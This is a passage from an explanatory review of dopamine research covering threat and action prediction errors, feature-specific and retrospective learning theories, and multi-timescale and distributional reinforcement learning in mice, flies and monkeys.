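When Zafiri and colleagues left out the shock at random on half the trials, the fibres showed no dip, which doesn't fit a simple shock predictor. A predictor that learns only from positive errors can only raise its estimate. Its estimate for a tone that brings a shock half the time would climb to the same level as for a tone that always does, whereas the ordinary rule would settle halfway. Mice do stop fearing harmless tones, so something else must supply the downward correction. It may come from other midbrain dopamine cells, which fire when an expected unpleasant event fails to happen.

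The researchers also used light to stimulate the dopamine fibres. When they did this during a weak shock, the mice learned more fear, and when they inhibited the fibres during a shock, the mice learned less. Stimulating the fibres without a shock produced no learning. A true error signal should have raised the tone's value even without a shock, but this control used only four mice. Perhaps dopamine sets how much the tail learns, while another input signals danger. Zafiri and colleagues lean towards a similar explanation. They also note that another laboratory inhibited the same fibres during training and impaired the recall of fear but not its acquisition, and they don't know why.

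Dopamine does not carry such an error about unpleasant events in every brain region. In *Nucleus accumbens dopamine tracks aversive stimulus duration and prediction*, rats heard tones followed by a burst of noise at 80 or 96 decibels. Dopamine in the accumbens fell during the noise by about the same amount whether the noise was louder or softer than the tone had led the rats to expect.

### Movements in the same place

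Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues also recorded in the tail but came to a different conclusion in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025). Their mice heard a cloud of mostly low or mostly high tones and had to go to the left or right port for a reward. Dopamine in the tail rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording. It didn't respond to the sounds alone, and larger or smaller rewards than expected made no significant difference.

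The signal faded as the mice learned, and changes in their speed or turning could not fully explain the decline. It was smaller when a mouse repeated its previous response to the same sound, and it grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound. Greenstreet and colleagues conclude that it is an *action prediction error*, the difference between the action the animal takes and how strongly it had predicted that action. For example, a mouse that goes left has an error of 0.5 if it predicted that action with probability 0.5, and 0.05 if it predicted it with probability 0.95.

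Stimulating dopamine release in the tail of the striatum at the moment of choice gradually biased mice towards that choice over the session. It did not affect the current trial, and stimulation at the time of the outcome had no effect. In a simulation, a learner with only this signal never mastered the task because it kept repeating its own random choices. Adding the signal to an ordinary reward learner sped up learning once the right choices had become common. This predictor therefore learns from the animal's own behaviour, not from an innate signal, and it seems to build habits.

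A shock makes a mouse jump, and the jump becomes more predictable with practice, so an action error could explain part of what Zafiri and colleagues saw. An action error doesn't easily explain why the response to the tone grew, since the error for freezing should shrink as freezing becomes routine. Greenstreet and colleagues also found responses to threats in the same mice that showed the movement signal. They suggest that two genetically distinct kinds of dopamine cell reach the tail, one for threat and one for movement. Both teams recorded the summed light from many fibres, so their recordings can't determine whether this is right.

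The lesion results also conflict. Removing the tail's dopamine slowed reward learning in the task with two kinds of sound and two ports, but not in Zafiri and colleagues' task, where a tone meant that a reward was available. The claim that the tail isn't needed for reward learning therefore holds for simple associations, but may fail when the animal has to match sounds to movements.

### Fruit flies

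Flies learn about odours in the mushroom body, where each compartment has its own dopamine cells. Researchers can switch the cell types on and off one at a time. According to a list in *Systematic analysis of mushroom body-innervating dopaminergic neuron activity in different physiological states* (Lee, Chiang and colleagues, 2025), a lasting memory that an odour means water depends on one type, β′1, while a lasting memory for sugar depends on four others. Short-term memories for water and sugar both need a type called γ4.

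One experiment tested whether need alone changes these dopamine neurons in flies. After 16 hours without water or 24 hours without food, neither the level of an enzyme that makes dopamine nor the neurons' activity changed significantly in the 13 types measured. The method adds up activity over long periods, so it could have missed brief changes. But the result agrees with the mouse work, in which switching on thirst cells barely affected dopamine on its own but strengthened the response to water. Hunger and thirst seem to act mainly by changing the response to food and water.

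Many subtypes of mammalian dopamine cell differ in which part of the striatum they reach. *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center* compares this arrangement to the insect mushroom body but adds that the logic of the mammalian division isn't yet clear.

### One reward, many features

Dopamine cells could also differ from one another in a brain that has only one reward. The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward* describes how the Princeton theorist Nathaniel Daw came to this view. Ben Engelhard, who worked with Daw and the neuroscientist Ilana Witten, had recorded VTA cells in mice that ran down a virtual corridor and earned water by turning to the side where more towers had appeared. Daw expected the classic account to fit, but some cells responded to towers, others to movement and others to position in the maze.

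The explanation that Daw, Witten, Engelhard and their colleague Rachel Lee proposed is the *feature-specific* model. The brain describes the current situation by a list of features φ₁, φ₂ and so on, and value is their weighted sum, V = Σ wᵢφᵢ. No dopamine cell gets input about every feature. Each one calculates an error from its own share of the value, plus an equal share of the reward:

δᵢ = r/N + wᵢ(γφᵢ′ − φᵢ)

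where N is the number of cells and φᵢ′ is the feature's next level. Take two cells, one with input about a tone of weight 0.6 and the other about a light of weight 0.3. There is no discounting, and both stimuli end when juice worth 1 arrives.

| Event | Tone cell | Light cell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone comes on | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Light comes on | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Juice arrives | 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 | 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 | 0.1 |

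The two cells' signals add up to exactly the classic reward prediction error. If their dopamine mixes as it spreads through the striatum, the animal learns just as it would from a single signal. There is still one reward and one value, even though the two cells look like specialists.

Responses to outcomes distinguish this model most clearly from separate predictors. In the feature-specific model, cells differ in their responses to cues and movements but share a response to reward, whereas separate predictors should respond differently to the outcome itself. The maze recordings favour the feature-specific model, since cells that differed greatly in the corridor responded rather uniformly to the water at the end. Their responses to towers also depended on value. A tower on the side that already had more towers, which made a correct choice more likely, caused a larger response than a tower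 on the side with fewer.

In the other experiments, cells did differ in which outcomes they responded to. Some cells responded to water in the body and others to nutrients, and the tail responded much more to shocks than to rewards. A single reward doesn't explain these differences, however the brain divides up its features.

Lesions can also test whether the tail specializes by cue or by outcome. If dopamine doesn't mix fully and the tail handles features of sound, removing its dopamine should impair all learning about tones, whether they predict shocks or rewards. If the tail predicts shocks, the lesion should impair learning about shocks from any cue. Zafiri and colleagues' mice had trouble with tones and lights that predicted shocks but not with tones that predicted rewards, so the impairment depended on the outcome. But they learned normally that a place was dangerous, which they shouldn't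 have if the tail were a general shock predictor. The tail seems to specialize by both cue and outcome, predicting threats from distinct signals such as tones and lights.

Both kinds of division may well exist at different scales. The model's proponents mainly want to explain differences between neighbouring cells in the VTA, and accept that distant regions may differ for other reasons. Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons*, recorded 52 identified cells in mice that had learned that a tone meant a reward. Of these, 16 cells carried information about the reward, 17 about licking, 9 about the tone and 8 about other movement, and 13 cells carried more than one kind. A cell's position in the midbrain explained little of this variation, but its likely target in the striatum, which the researchers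 inferred from its position and the proteins it contained, explained more.

*Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* reports another result that supports the feature-specific model. If dopamine cells get their features from the part of the striatum they supply, the two should respond to the same things. The dopamine cells that supply the dorsomedial striatum do respond to visual stimuli, and so does that region, even before any training. But the cells' visual signal could instead come from the superior colliculus, a visual centre in the midbrain, in which case the match would be weak evidence for the model. Joshua Dudman, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that the model fits the data only qualitatively.

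A result from Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex*, is hard to fit with either reading. Dopamine cells fired more both when rats received a different number of drops than they expected and when only the flavour changed. A rat that likes both flavours equally has no reward error when one replaces the other. But if the cells fire more whatever the new flavour is, the burst doesn't indicate which flavour came, so it couldn't by itself correct a predictor for a particular kind of reward.

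### The dispute over prediction errors

Vijay Namboodiri disputes the assumption, shared by all the work described so far, that dopamine carries prediction errors of some kind. In *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories*, an essay in The Transmitter, he argues that the prediction-error account is a family of models that differ from one experiment to the next. Modellers can choose how to divide a task into states, which gives them almost unlimited freedom to fit the data afterwards. He gives the example of someone who feels sick soon after eating at a new restaurant. That person probably learns by looking back for a cause, not by carrying a prediction forward from the first bite.

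In his theory, a meaningful event such as a reward triggers learning, and the brain stores how often a given cue came before it. Suppose an animal hears 100 tones and gets 10 rewards, each straight after a tone. Looking forward, a tone brings a reward 10% of the time. Looking back, a tone preceded 100% of the rewards. The animal can calculate the forward prediction from the stored figure with Bayes' rule, 100% × 10/100 = 10%. In this theory, dopamine signals that an event is meaningful enough to trigger this backward learning. His group reported in 2022 that the theory predicted dopamine release better than the classic model in 11 tests. For example, the classic model predicts that the response to repeated unexpected sugar rewards will shrink, but the measured response grew.

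Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, taught two groups of mice that a tone meant sugar water, with either 60 or 600 seconds between trials. The first group needed about 94 trials to learn and the second about 9, so both took roughly an hour and a half of training, and the first group's extra trials didn't speed up learning. Dopamine responses to the tone appeared after 36 trials in the first group and 3.6 in the second. Gaps of 30 and 300 seconds gave the same tenfold difference, and a similar rule held for shocks.

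The standard update rule is compatible with this, because its learning rate α is a free parameter that a modeller could make proportional to the time between rewards. But the rule doesn't predict that relationship, whereas Namboodiri's theory does. The finding is stronger evidence against the usual versions of the account than against prediction errors in general.

Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, tried to test the principle itself. Mice learned that tones A and B each brought sugar half the time. One group then heard A without sugar until they stopped responding to it, and when the sugar returned they relearned within a few trials. Another group heard A without sugar mixed with rewarded trials of B. These mice relearned about as slowly as they had first learned, and 40% never relearned. According to the backward-looking theory,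 each sugar reward that came without A weakened the link between sugar and A. When the researchers suppressed dopamine at those rewards, the link remained.

Prediction-error models can explain some of this if the animal infers hidden contexts, such as "training" and "no more sugar", and learns separate values in each. One such model matched the results from the first two groups but not the effect of suppressing dopamine. So the researchers gave another group several days of A without sugar, followed on later days by rewarded trials of B. Hidden-context models predict that the memory of A would survive, because the animals have already assigned the absence of sugar to a new context, but the memory faded.

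Joe Paton, a neuroscientist at the Champalimaud Centre in Lisbon, defended the classic account in The Transmitter, saying that his group had rerun the 2022 tests and could explain most of the data with prediction-error models. He thought Namboodiri had refuted one version of the model, not the whole class. Namboodiri agreed that this was fair, but objected that animals can't use a different algorithm for every paper. A backward-looking theory also has trouble explaining the light-driven dopamine that Campbell and colleagues measured, because their mice had learned no task to look back on. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* describes general agreement that prediction errors drive learning, but much controversy about how the brain computes them and what information they include.

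The classic account seems to describe fast dopamine signals near a reward well, but Burke and Jeong's results show that it doesn't fully explain how fast animals learn or what they retain. Much of the new evidence comes from Namboodiri's own group. Either theory works with one kind of outcome or many, so the number of predictors is partly a separate question. In rats, Jeong and colleagues found that erasure was specific to the type of reward. If looking back from one reward leaves the memory of another intact, the brain must record which reward it was, whatever the dopamine signal represents.

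### The limits of recordings and lesions

How researchers label a dopamine cell depends on which stimuli they tested. Of Avvisati and colleagues' 52 cells, 20 were unrelated to the tone, the reward, licking or movement, and may respond to something nobody tried. According to earlier studies that Zafiri and colleagues cite, the "shock" fibres in the tail also respond to air puffs, loud sounds and novel objects, but not to bitter tastes. Their innate signal, if they have just one, may be closer to possible danger in the surroundings than to pain. These fibres would not warn the animal off spoiled food.

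Lesions and silencing can show that learning depends on a group of cells, which recordings alone can't, but they don't show what information the cells supplied. A mouse could be equally slow to fear a tone whether the damaged region carried an error signal, controlled how fast other regions learn, or helped tell sounds apart. Artificial stimulation helps distinguish these possibilities, and in the tail it provided evidence against the simplest one.

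Even if one cell type matched one outcome perfectly, it would still be unclear how its signal is used downstream. Signals for water and food could train two predictions that stay separate until the animal chooses, or they could both adjust one common value, so that the distinction is lost at the first connection. To find out, an experimenter has to change how much the animal values a single outcome, for instance by letting it drink its fill, and see whether its choices shift before it can relearn.

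## Recordings of many time horizons and degrees of optimism in dopamine cells

Two dopamine cells that respond to the same drop of water may encode different predictions about it. One may discount future water steeply and the other hardly at all, or one may predict the better of the possible outcomes and the other the worse. Most of the evidence for both differences comes from VTA cells in mice waiting for water.

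### Why one discounted value is ambiguous

Suppose one cue promises a reward of 1 after one second and another promises a reward of 4 after three seconds. With a discount factor of 0.5 per second, both cues have a value of 0.5, so an agent with only this predictor can't tell a small early reward from a large late one. A second predictor with γ = 0.9 separates them:

| Cue | Value at γ = 0.5 | Value at γ = 0.9 | Ratio |
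|---|---|---|---|
| 1 after one second | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 4 after three seconds | 0.5 | 2.92 | 5.83 |
| 2 after one second | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The ratio of the two values is always 1.8ᵗ, where t is the delay, because the size of the reward cancels out. The agent can work out the delay from the ratio, and then the reward's size from either value.

If several rewards are on the way, the agent needs more predictors. Each predictor i learns the sum

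Vᵢ = E[r₁]γᵢ + E[r₂]γᵢ² + E[r₃]γᵢ³ + …

where E[r₁] is the reward expected after one step, E[r₂] after two, and so on. These are simultaneous equations with the expected rewards as unknowns. Suppose rewards can come only after one or two steps, and the values are 1.25 at γ = 0.5 and 2.61 at γ = 0.9. The only solution is a reward of 2 after one step and 1 after two. With as many different discount factors as possible reward times, there is always exactly one solution. As Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, point out, the step from rewards over time to values over γ is a discrete Laplace transform. It can be inverted, so a full set of values contains the whole expected schedule of rewards.

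In practice, the inversion is sensitive to noise. With discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, a 10% error in the ratio shifts the estimated delay by about 0.16 seconds. With 0.85 and 0.9, the same error shifts it by 1.7 seconds. Masset and colleagues therefore used a regularized inverse, which is less sensitive but gives a blurrier schedule.

An agent that chooses by adding up values with different time horizons can play forever while always planning to work tomorrow. The agents that Masset and colleagues simulated avoid this problem because they keep the values separate. Another network takes these values as a description of the situation and learns what to do.

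### Simulated benefits

In the simulations, an agent moved along a track of 15 positions with a reward at one of them. In each episode, it learned the value of the starting cue from scratch with the ordinary update rule, using discount factors of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.99 in parallel. A small neural network then used the three values to answer a question about the reward. For comparison, the researchers gave the network three values all learned with the single discount factor that worked best. They also randomly varied the learning rate and the number of updates so that the network could not memorize the exact value for each reward size and delay.

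The network did better on all four questions with three different discount factors. The first question was when the reward would come, regardless of its size. The second was what the cue would be worth under *hyperbolic discounting*, in which value drops quickly at first and more slowly later, as it tends to in the choices of people and animals.

The third question was how to work out when a reward will come if learning is still incomplete. Suppose the monkey learns, with a learning rate of 0.5, that a light leads to a waiting state and then to juice. The light's value is 0.25γ after two trials and γ after many. With a single predictor, a low value could mean that the juice is far away or that the monkey has hardly started learning. But the ratio between the values at γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.5 is 1.8 both after two trials and after many, because incomplete learning shrinks both values by the same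 factor. The general proof assumes that rewards are positive and always come at the same times.

The last question was what the cue was truly worth, given only a single trip along a track with small random rewards at every position. A short horizon helps if the main reward is close, because it leaves out the noise further on, but it misses a main reward that is far away. The researchers reported results for a related maze with two forks. A sure reward of 1 lay close to one fork and far from the other, and every other position gave a random reward between −0.5 and 0.5. After learning from only three trips, an agent with γ = 0.6 chose correctly 77% of the time, one with γ = 0.99 did so 83% of the time, and one with both values did so 94% of the time.

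These results show what a decoder can extract after training on many episodes with feedback on every answer. The maze agent also has to know which horizon to trust at each fork. Masset and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can sometimes infer this from the values, but that in other situations it would need a separate estimate of its uncertainty.

### Cells with different horizons

To look for multiple horizons in the brain, Masset and colleagues trained eight mice with four odours, each followed by water after a different delay (0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds). They recorded 78 identified dopamine cells in the VTA and analysed 50. On average, the cells responded less to odours that predicted longer delays. Individual cells varied widely. Some responded strongly only to the odour for the shortest delay, while the responses of others declined gradually as the delay grew.

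The mean discount factor was 0.56 per second, close to Campbell and colleagues' 0.53, with a standard deviation of 0.21. A cell one standard deviation below the mean (γ = 0.35) discounts water 3.75 seconds away to about 2% of its full value, and a cell one standard deviation above (γ = 0.77) discounts it to about 38%.

An exponential curve fitted the individual cells better than a hyperbolic one, consistent with the standard update rule. An earlier study had found hyperbolic discounting in single cells, but Masset and colleagues suspect it was biased because its zero-delay measure was the response to unannounced rewards, which tends to be large. Exponential cells could still give the whole animal hyperbolic-looking preferences. If an animal averages the two cells above, for example, value falls by 44% in the first second, 36% in the second and 30% in the third. The micro-agents in *Temporal-Difference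 Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* produce the same effect.

The researchers then decoded the delay from the cells' responses. They estimated each cell's discount factor from half the trials, built the inverse transform from these estimates and applied it to the responses on the other half. The decoded delays came close to the true ones. Decoding failed when they shuffled the cells' identities. For the three longer delays, their method worked better than a model in which every cell had the same discount factor.

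The team excluded about a third of the recorded cells from this result. They dropped 17 because the fitted curve didn't predict held-out trials, and others because they fired too little or lay outside the target region. Excluding the poorly fitted cells is reasonable, since many of them also responded weakly to reward. But the spread of discount factors describes only the cells that behave like textbook reward predictors.

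In a second task, the mice watched a virtual corridor move past at constant speed and received water after 7.35 seconds. Of 90 cells, 53 steadily increased their firing as the reward approached, 32 steadily decreased it, and 5 did neither. Differences in discounting can explain why both patterns occur in the same task. Suppose the value V grows by 25% each second until the water arrives. A cell with discount factor γ then has a prediction error per second of γ × 1.25V − V. This is zero if γ = 0.8. If γ = 0.9, it is +0.125V, which rises as V grows, and if γ = 0.6, it is −0.25V, which becomes more negative. If value doesn't grow at a constant percentage rate, cells with intermediate discount factors can ramp up and then down, or the reverse, and the researchers saw this too.

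The team recorded 43 cells in both tasks on the same day, and the two estimates of a cell's discount factor had a rank correlation of 0.45. This supports the idea that a cell's horizon is its own property, because the corridor had no odours and the team estimated the factors from different kinds of response. But the two estimates don't share most of their variation, and measurements from one day can't show that a cell keeps its horizon for weeks. Such a property may come from the circuit. Campbell and colleagues found that a brief input from the striatum causes a burst of dopamine followed by a larger dip, and that the ratio of burst to dip sets the discount factor, γ. If this ratio differed between cells, their horizons would differ too.

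Time horizons also seem to vary roughly with location in the brain. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that in rats, the horizons of dopamine signals shorten from the ventral to the dorsomedial to the dorsolateral striatum. In monkeys, *Topographic distinction in long-term value signals* describes a deep, ventromedial cell whose responses fitted the value of several future rewards (γ = 0.66) and a dorsolateral cell that reflected only the immediate reward (γ = 0). Masset and colleagues found no relation between horizon and position, but they recorded from a narrow strip of the midbrain.

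A cell's discount factor did not correlate with how steeply the mouse's licking declined with delay. So it is unlikely that some cells appeared to have short time horizons simply because the mice were impatient in those sessions. But the result also provides no evidence that the cells' time horizons affect the mouse's behavior.

### Learning a distribution from asymmetric errors

Cells can also differ in how they treat errors in the two directions. Suppose predictor i uses one learning rate for pleasant surprises and another for disappointments:

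Vᵢ ← Vᵢ + αᵢ⁺δᵢ if δᵢ is positive, and Vᵢ ← Vᵢ + αᵢ⁻δᵢ if it is negative.

Its *optimism* is τᵢ = αᵢ⁺/(αᵢ⁺ + αᵢ⁻). If a cue leads to a reward of 0 or 10 with equal chance, the predictor stops drifting when the average upward step equals the average downward step:

½αᵢ⁺(10 − Vᵢ) = ½αᵢ⁻Vᵢ, so Vᵢ = 10τᵢ.

The optimistic predictor in the jump example weights positive errors three times as heavily as negative ones, so its τ is 0.75 and it settles at 7.5. Statisticians call the values where such predictors settle *expectiles*.

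If the cue always brought 5, every predictor would settle at 5, however optimistic it was. The average prediction of an evenly balanced set is 5 in both cases, but the spread of predictions shows whether the reward is certain or a gamble. An animal could be cautious by relying on the pessimistic predictors or bold by relying on the optimistic ones.

The theory predicts that the same drop of water should excite one dopamine cell and inhibit another, because the drop can be better than a pessimistic cell predicts and worse than an optimistic cell predicts. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, tested this with recordings from mice that received one of seven amounts of water at random, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. The *reversal point*, the amount at which a cell's response changes from a dip to a burst, ranged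 across cells from between the two smallest drops to between the two largest. Estimates of the reversal point from separate halves of the trials correlated at 0.58. A drop of 5 microlitres significantly excited 13 of the 40 cells and inhibited 10. In a single mouse it excited 6 of 16 cells and inhibited 5, so differences between animals can't fully explain the variation between cells.

The choice of time window may partly explain why Eshel and colleagues saw only scaled copies of one response. Dabney and colleagues ignored the first 200 milliseconds, when cells burst for drops of every size, and that early burst could hide differences in reversal point between cells.

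A second experiment used cues that meant a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of water. The update rule predicts the following values for a reward of 10:

| Optimism τ | 10% cue | 50% cue | 90% cue | Position of the 50% cue between the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.36 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 30% of the way up |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 9.64 | 70% |

If all cells shared one prediction, they would all place the 50% cue at the same point on this scale. Of 31 cells, 10 were significantly optimistic and 9 significantly pessimistic, but chance would produce only about 3 in total. Nearby inhibitory cells, which probably supply the prediction that dopamine cells subtract, showed the same mixture of optimism and pessimism. A cell's optimism was unrelated to how much the mouse licked.

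The most specific prediction is that a cell's reversal point should depend on its asymmetry. A cell whose response rises steeply for rewards above its reversal point and falls gently for rewards below it should be optimistic, with a high reversal point. The researchers found this correlation across all the cells and also within the mouse with the most cells. Simple noise would not produce this correlation. They also reconstructed the approximate distribution of drop sizes from the reversal points and asymmetries.

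### Maps of time and amount

Those reconstructions used the cells' responses to the water itself, when it was too late for the mouse to act. In *Signatures and Consequences of Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Sousa (2024) asked whether responses to the cue already contain the information, and whether cells encode time and amount together. The published version is *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (2025).

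Six mice learned five odours. Four predicted 4.5 microlitres of water after 0, 1.5, 3 or 6 seconds, and the fifth predicted a variable amount with the same average after 3 seconds. The 43 identified dopamine cells again had a wide range of discount factors. Five had an estimated discount factor above 1, which would mean that water is worth more the later it comes. Three of the five had no trials with zero delay, and when Sousa substituted another response for the missing one, their estimates no longer differed significantly from 1.

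A dopamine cell may respond weakly to an odour because it is pessimistic or because it discounts delayed rewards steeply, so differences in discounting can hide differences in optimism. After Sousa corrected for each cell's discounting and overall responsiveness, the remaining differences in response to the odour that predicted a variable amount of water matched the cells' reversal points, measured when the water arrived. The cells' activity in a 450-millisecond window after an odour was enough to reconstruct a map of how likely each amount of water was at each future time.

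The map also seems to follow what the mouse expects. On trials when mice began licking earlier, the decoded reward time was earlier too. After a run of large rewards, the decoded amount rose and the decoded time stayed the same. The licking finding doesn't contradict Masset and colleagues' result, because they asked whether short-sighted cells go with impatient mice. Cells can keep fixed horizons while the reward time they jointly represent varies from trial to trial.

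Still, no single mouse provided a complete map. According to the published supplement, two of the six mice provided 29 of the 43 cells, and no session yielded more than six cells. The researchers therefore pooled responses from different days and animals, as Masset and colleagues did for most of their decoding. Both decoders also needed each cell's discount factor in advance. The brain would have to learn these factors or have them built into its wiring, and a person trying to read such predictions would also need to know them.

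Sousa also found that the cells adapt. When the shortest or longest delay stopped occurring, their discount factors shifted roughly as they would under an *efficient code*, which uses a limited number of cells to represent the outcomes that actually happen. For example, if rewards never come soon, few cells should focus on the next half second. A cell's time horizon is therefore not completely fixed, although the cells could keep their order from most to least short-sighted as they all shift.

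### Variance in the striatum

If dopamine cells send a range of errors, the striatum should learn a range of values. *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning* (Lowet, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested this in mice with six odours. Two odours predicted no water, two predicted exactly 4 microlitres, and two predicted either 2 or 6 microlitres with equal chance. The mice licked equally for the certain and the variable water, so movement or preference would be unlikely to explain a neural difference between them. Using two odours for each outcome let the researchers separate the effect of variance from the effect of smell.

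The study's 2024 preprint describes 13,997 cells from 12 mice. The largest pattern in their activity separated odours that meant water from those that didn't, and a much smaller pattern separated certain from variable water. A decoder trained on one certain and one variable odour could also tell the other certain and variable odours apart better than chance, so the activity represents variance in a way that generalizes across odours. The population as a whole carries this signal, since single cells tuned to variance were rarer than odour tuning alone would predict.

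In five mice, Lowet and colleagues destroyed much of the dopamine supply to the lower, outer part of the striatum on one side of the brain before training. Afterwards, that side still distinguished water from no water as well as the intact side did, but it was worse at separating certain from variable water and at identifying the odours themselves. Dopamine therefore seems necessary for representing variance normally, though the lesion doesn't show that it works through optimistic and pessimistic errors. It is less clear why the lesioned side still represented the average. Enough dopamine cells may have survived, the other half of the brain may have passed on what it had learned, or, more radically, learning an average may not need dopamine.

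The team proposed that the two main classes of output cell in the striatum divide the distribution between them. Connections onto cells with the D1 type of dopamine receptor tend to strengthen when dopamine rises, and connections onto cells with the D2 type tend to strengthen when it falls. D1 cells should therefore learn optimistic predictions and D2 cells pessimistic ones. In the model, a D2 cell also fires more when its prediction is low.

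One odour predicts either 2 or 6 microlitres of water, and another always predicts 4. For the variable odour, a predictor with degree of optimism τ learns to expect 2 + 4τ microlitres, so an optimist with τ = 0.75 expects 5 and a pessimist with τ = 0.25 expects 3. Lowet and colleagues imaged 945 D1 cells and 1,106 D2 cells, and the activity they recorded matched this pattern. In D1 cells, activity for the variable odour differed more from activity for no water than activity for the certain odour did, and in D2 cells it differed less.

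Finally, the team used light to excite or inhibit one class of cell at a time in the two seconds before the water was due. Exciting D1 cells or inhibiting D2 cells should raise the overall estimate of value, and the opposite manipulations should lower it. The model predicted these directions and which odours would show the largest changes in licking. For example, inhibiting D2 cells increased licking more after odours that signalled water than after those that signalled none, the opposite of what would happen if the mice were reaching their maximum lick rate. The model fitted better than the other codes the team tested, except for a close relative based on *quantiles*, which generalize the median as expectiles generalize the mean. So the experiment supports the idea that some cells learn optimistic estimates and others pessimistic ones, but it doesn't settle which statistic they learn.

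### Prefrontal cortex in monkeys

*Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex*, by Muller and colleagues, reports a similar pattern outside the dopamine system. Single cells in the anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal region involved in evaluating actions, made value predictions that varied in optimism. As in the dopamine data, the predictions correlated with how each cell scaled positive and negative errors. The variation held across features of the stimuli, so it wasn't just a preference for certain images. It also followed an anatomical gradient.

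The study also tested learning itself and found that cells differed consistently in how fast they learned from good and bad surprises, as the asymmetric update rule requires. The mouse dopamine data came from animals that already knew the task, so those data could show only the predictions after learning. The model doesn't explain all the variety among prefrontal cells, and finding similar variety in cortex and midbrain doesn't show which region it comes from.

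### Other explanations for the same data

Lowet and colleagues note that there are rival accounts of the dopamine data, some of which deny that the brain encodes probability at all. One alternative explanation is that a nerve cell can fire only so fast, so its response to reward has to flatten out. Suppose a cell responds to a reward x with x/(x + 4), a common form of *normalization*. A reward of 4 gives 0.5, a reward of 2 gives 0.33 and a reward of 6 gives 0.6. If the expected reward is 4, getting 2 less changes the response by 0.17, while getting 2 more changes it by only 0.1. The cell is pessimistic because its response flattens out, not because it is designed to handle risk.

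*Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* develops this idea and presents it as a mechanism for distributional learning. If cells differ in how their responses saturate, they will differ in asymmetry and learn different predictions, which would produce a real distributional code as a by-product. Sousa reaches a compatible conclusion by starting from the distributional learning rules and showing that they converge to an efficient code. Recordings of asymmetry alone therefore can't show whether the variety exists to represent risk.

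The opponent D1 and D2 cells may also have another purpose. *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency* presents the OpAL* model, in which the two pathways emphasize the good and bad outcomes of each action, and dopamine amplifies whichever pathway suits the environment. This helps an agent choose when rewards are rare, and it doesn't require the pathways to represent a distribution. OpAL* can explain why the two classes of cells oppose each other, but the particular distances between certain, variable and absent water are more direct evidence for Lowet and colleagues' account.

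The feature-specific model, in which cells receive different information about the situation but share one reward, could in principle explain why cells appear to have different time horizons. A cell that got its input mainly from the odour for the shortest delay would look short-sighted. It is less clear why that cell would also look short-sighted in a corridor without odours, so the correlation across tasks counts against this explanation, though only moderately given the size of the correlation.

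### Separate value estimates or one pooled error

In the simplest version of both theories, each dopamine cell's error corrects that cell's own value estimate, which is then used to compute its next error. At the other extreme, all the errors mix in the striatum and train a single value estimate.

Masset and colleagues fitted both versions to the corridor recordings and got similar results, so the ramps don't show which is right. The odour task is more informative. When an odour comes on, a cell's error is its discount factor times the value of the next moment, minus the same constant for every odour. If all cells used one shared value, their responses to the four odours would be spaced in the same proportions and differ only in scale and baseline. The cells' response curves instead had different shapes, which suggests that the values behind them are at least partly separate. A cell with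 a high firing threshold could also look short-sighted because weak inputs wouldn't reach the threshold, but this wouldn't readily explain why its firing falls on the way to a reward.

The evidence on optimism also suggests that dopamine cells have separate predictions. Dabney and colleagues tested several models without separate predictions and found that some could make cells appear to have different reversal points but conflicted with other parts of the data. For example, if all cells share one prediction and only scale their errors differently, reversal points should not rise with optimism, but in the recordings they do.

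Partial mixing may do little harm. In Masset and colleagues' simulations, the next value for each estimate was a weighted average, with weight λ on the mean of all the estimates and 1 − λ on its own estimate. With λ = 0.1, the agents kept most of the benefits of several horizons. Some mixing is also anatomically plausible, because neighbouring cells share inputs and dopamine spreads beyond the synapse.

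It is less certain that the D1 and D2 results require separate errors. *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns* compares a model in which each pathway has its own error with one in which the two values are added and a single error trains both. Because D1 cells learn mainly from positive errors and D2 cells from negative ones, their values can differ even with a single error. The striatum could therefore hold an optimistic and a pessimistic value while dopamine carries only one error. Lowet and colleagues' model assumes separate loops, but they leave the anatomy of these loops for future experiments to check.

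*Broadly-projecting mesolimbic dopamine neurons implement a distributional critic across the striatum* (Matias, 2025) reports that cells carrying a pure reward prediction error project to the outer shell of the nucleus accumbens and also widely across the striatum, and that they vary in optimism as a quantile-like code would. This complicates the picture of private loops, because a cell that reaches so many places can't easily correct just one estimate. In a separate experiment, the team used optical fibres to measure the combined activity of dopamine axons across the striatum and found that responses to unpleasant air puffs differed by region. Together, the experiments suggest that general reward cells vary in optimism and that there are also separate signals for particular outcomes.

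Parts of the striatum may not all benefit equally from this variety. Avvisati and colleagues built simulated learners from the asymmetries of cells that probably project to each part. The learners for the dorsomedial striatum and the nucleus accumbens core estimated rewards more accurately than one built from all the cells together. Those for the dorsolateral and ventrolateral striatum consistently underestimated rewards, so fully predicted rewards would still trigger dopamine release there.

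Even if the estimates are separate when the animal learns, they have to be combined before it acts. Lowet and colleagues speculate that later parts of the circuit reduce the distribution in stages, leaving a single value in the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex. They did not record that far along the circuit.

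## Experiments on how several values become one choice

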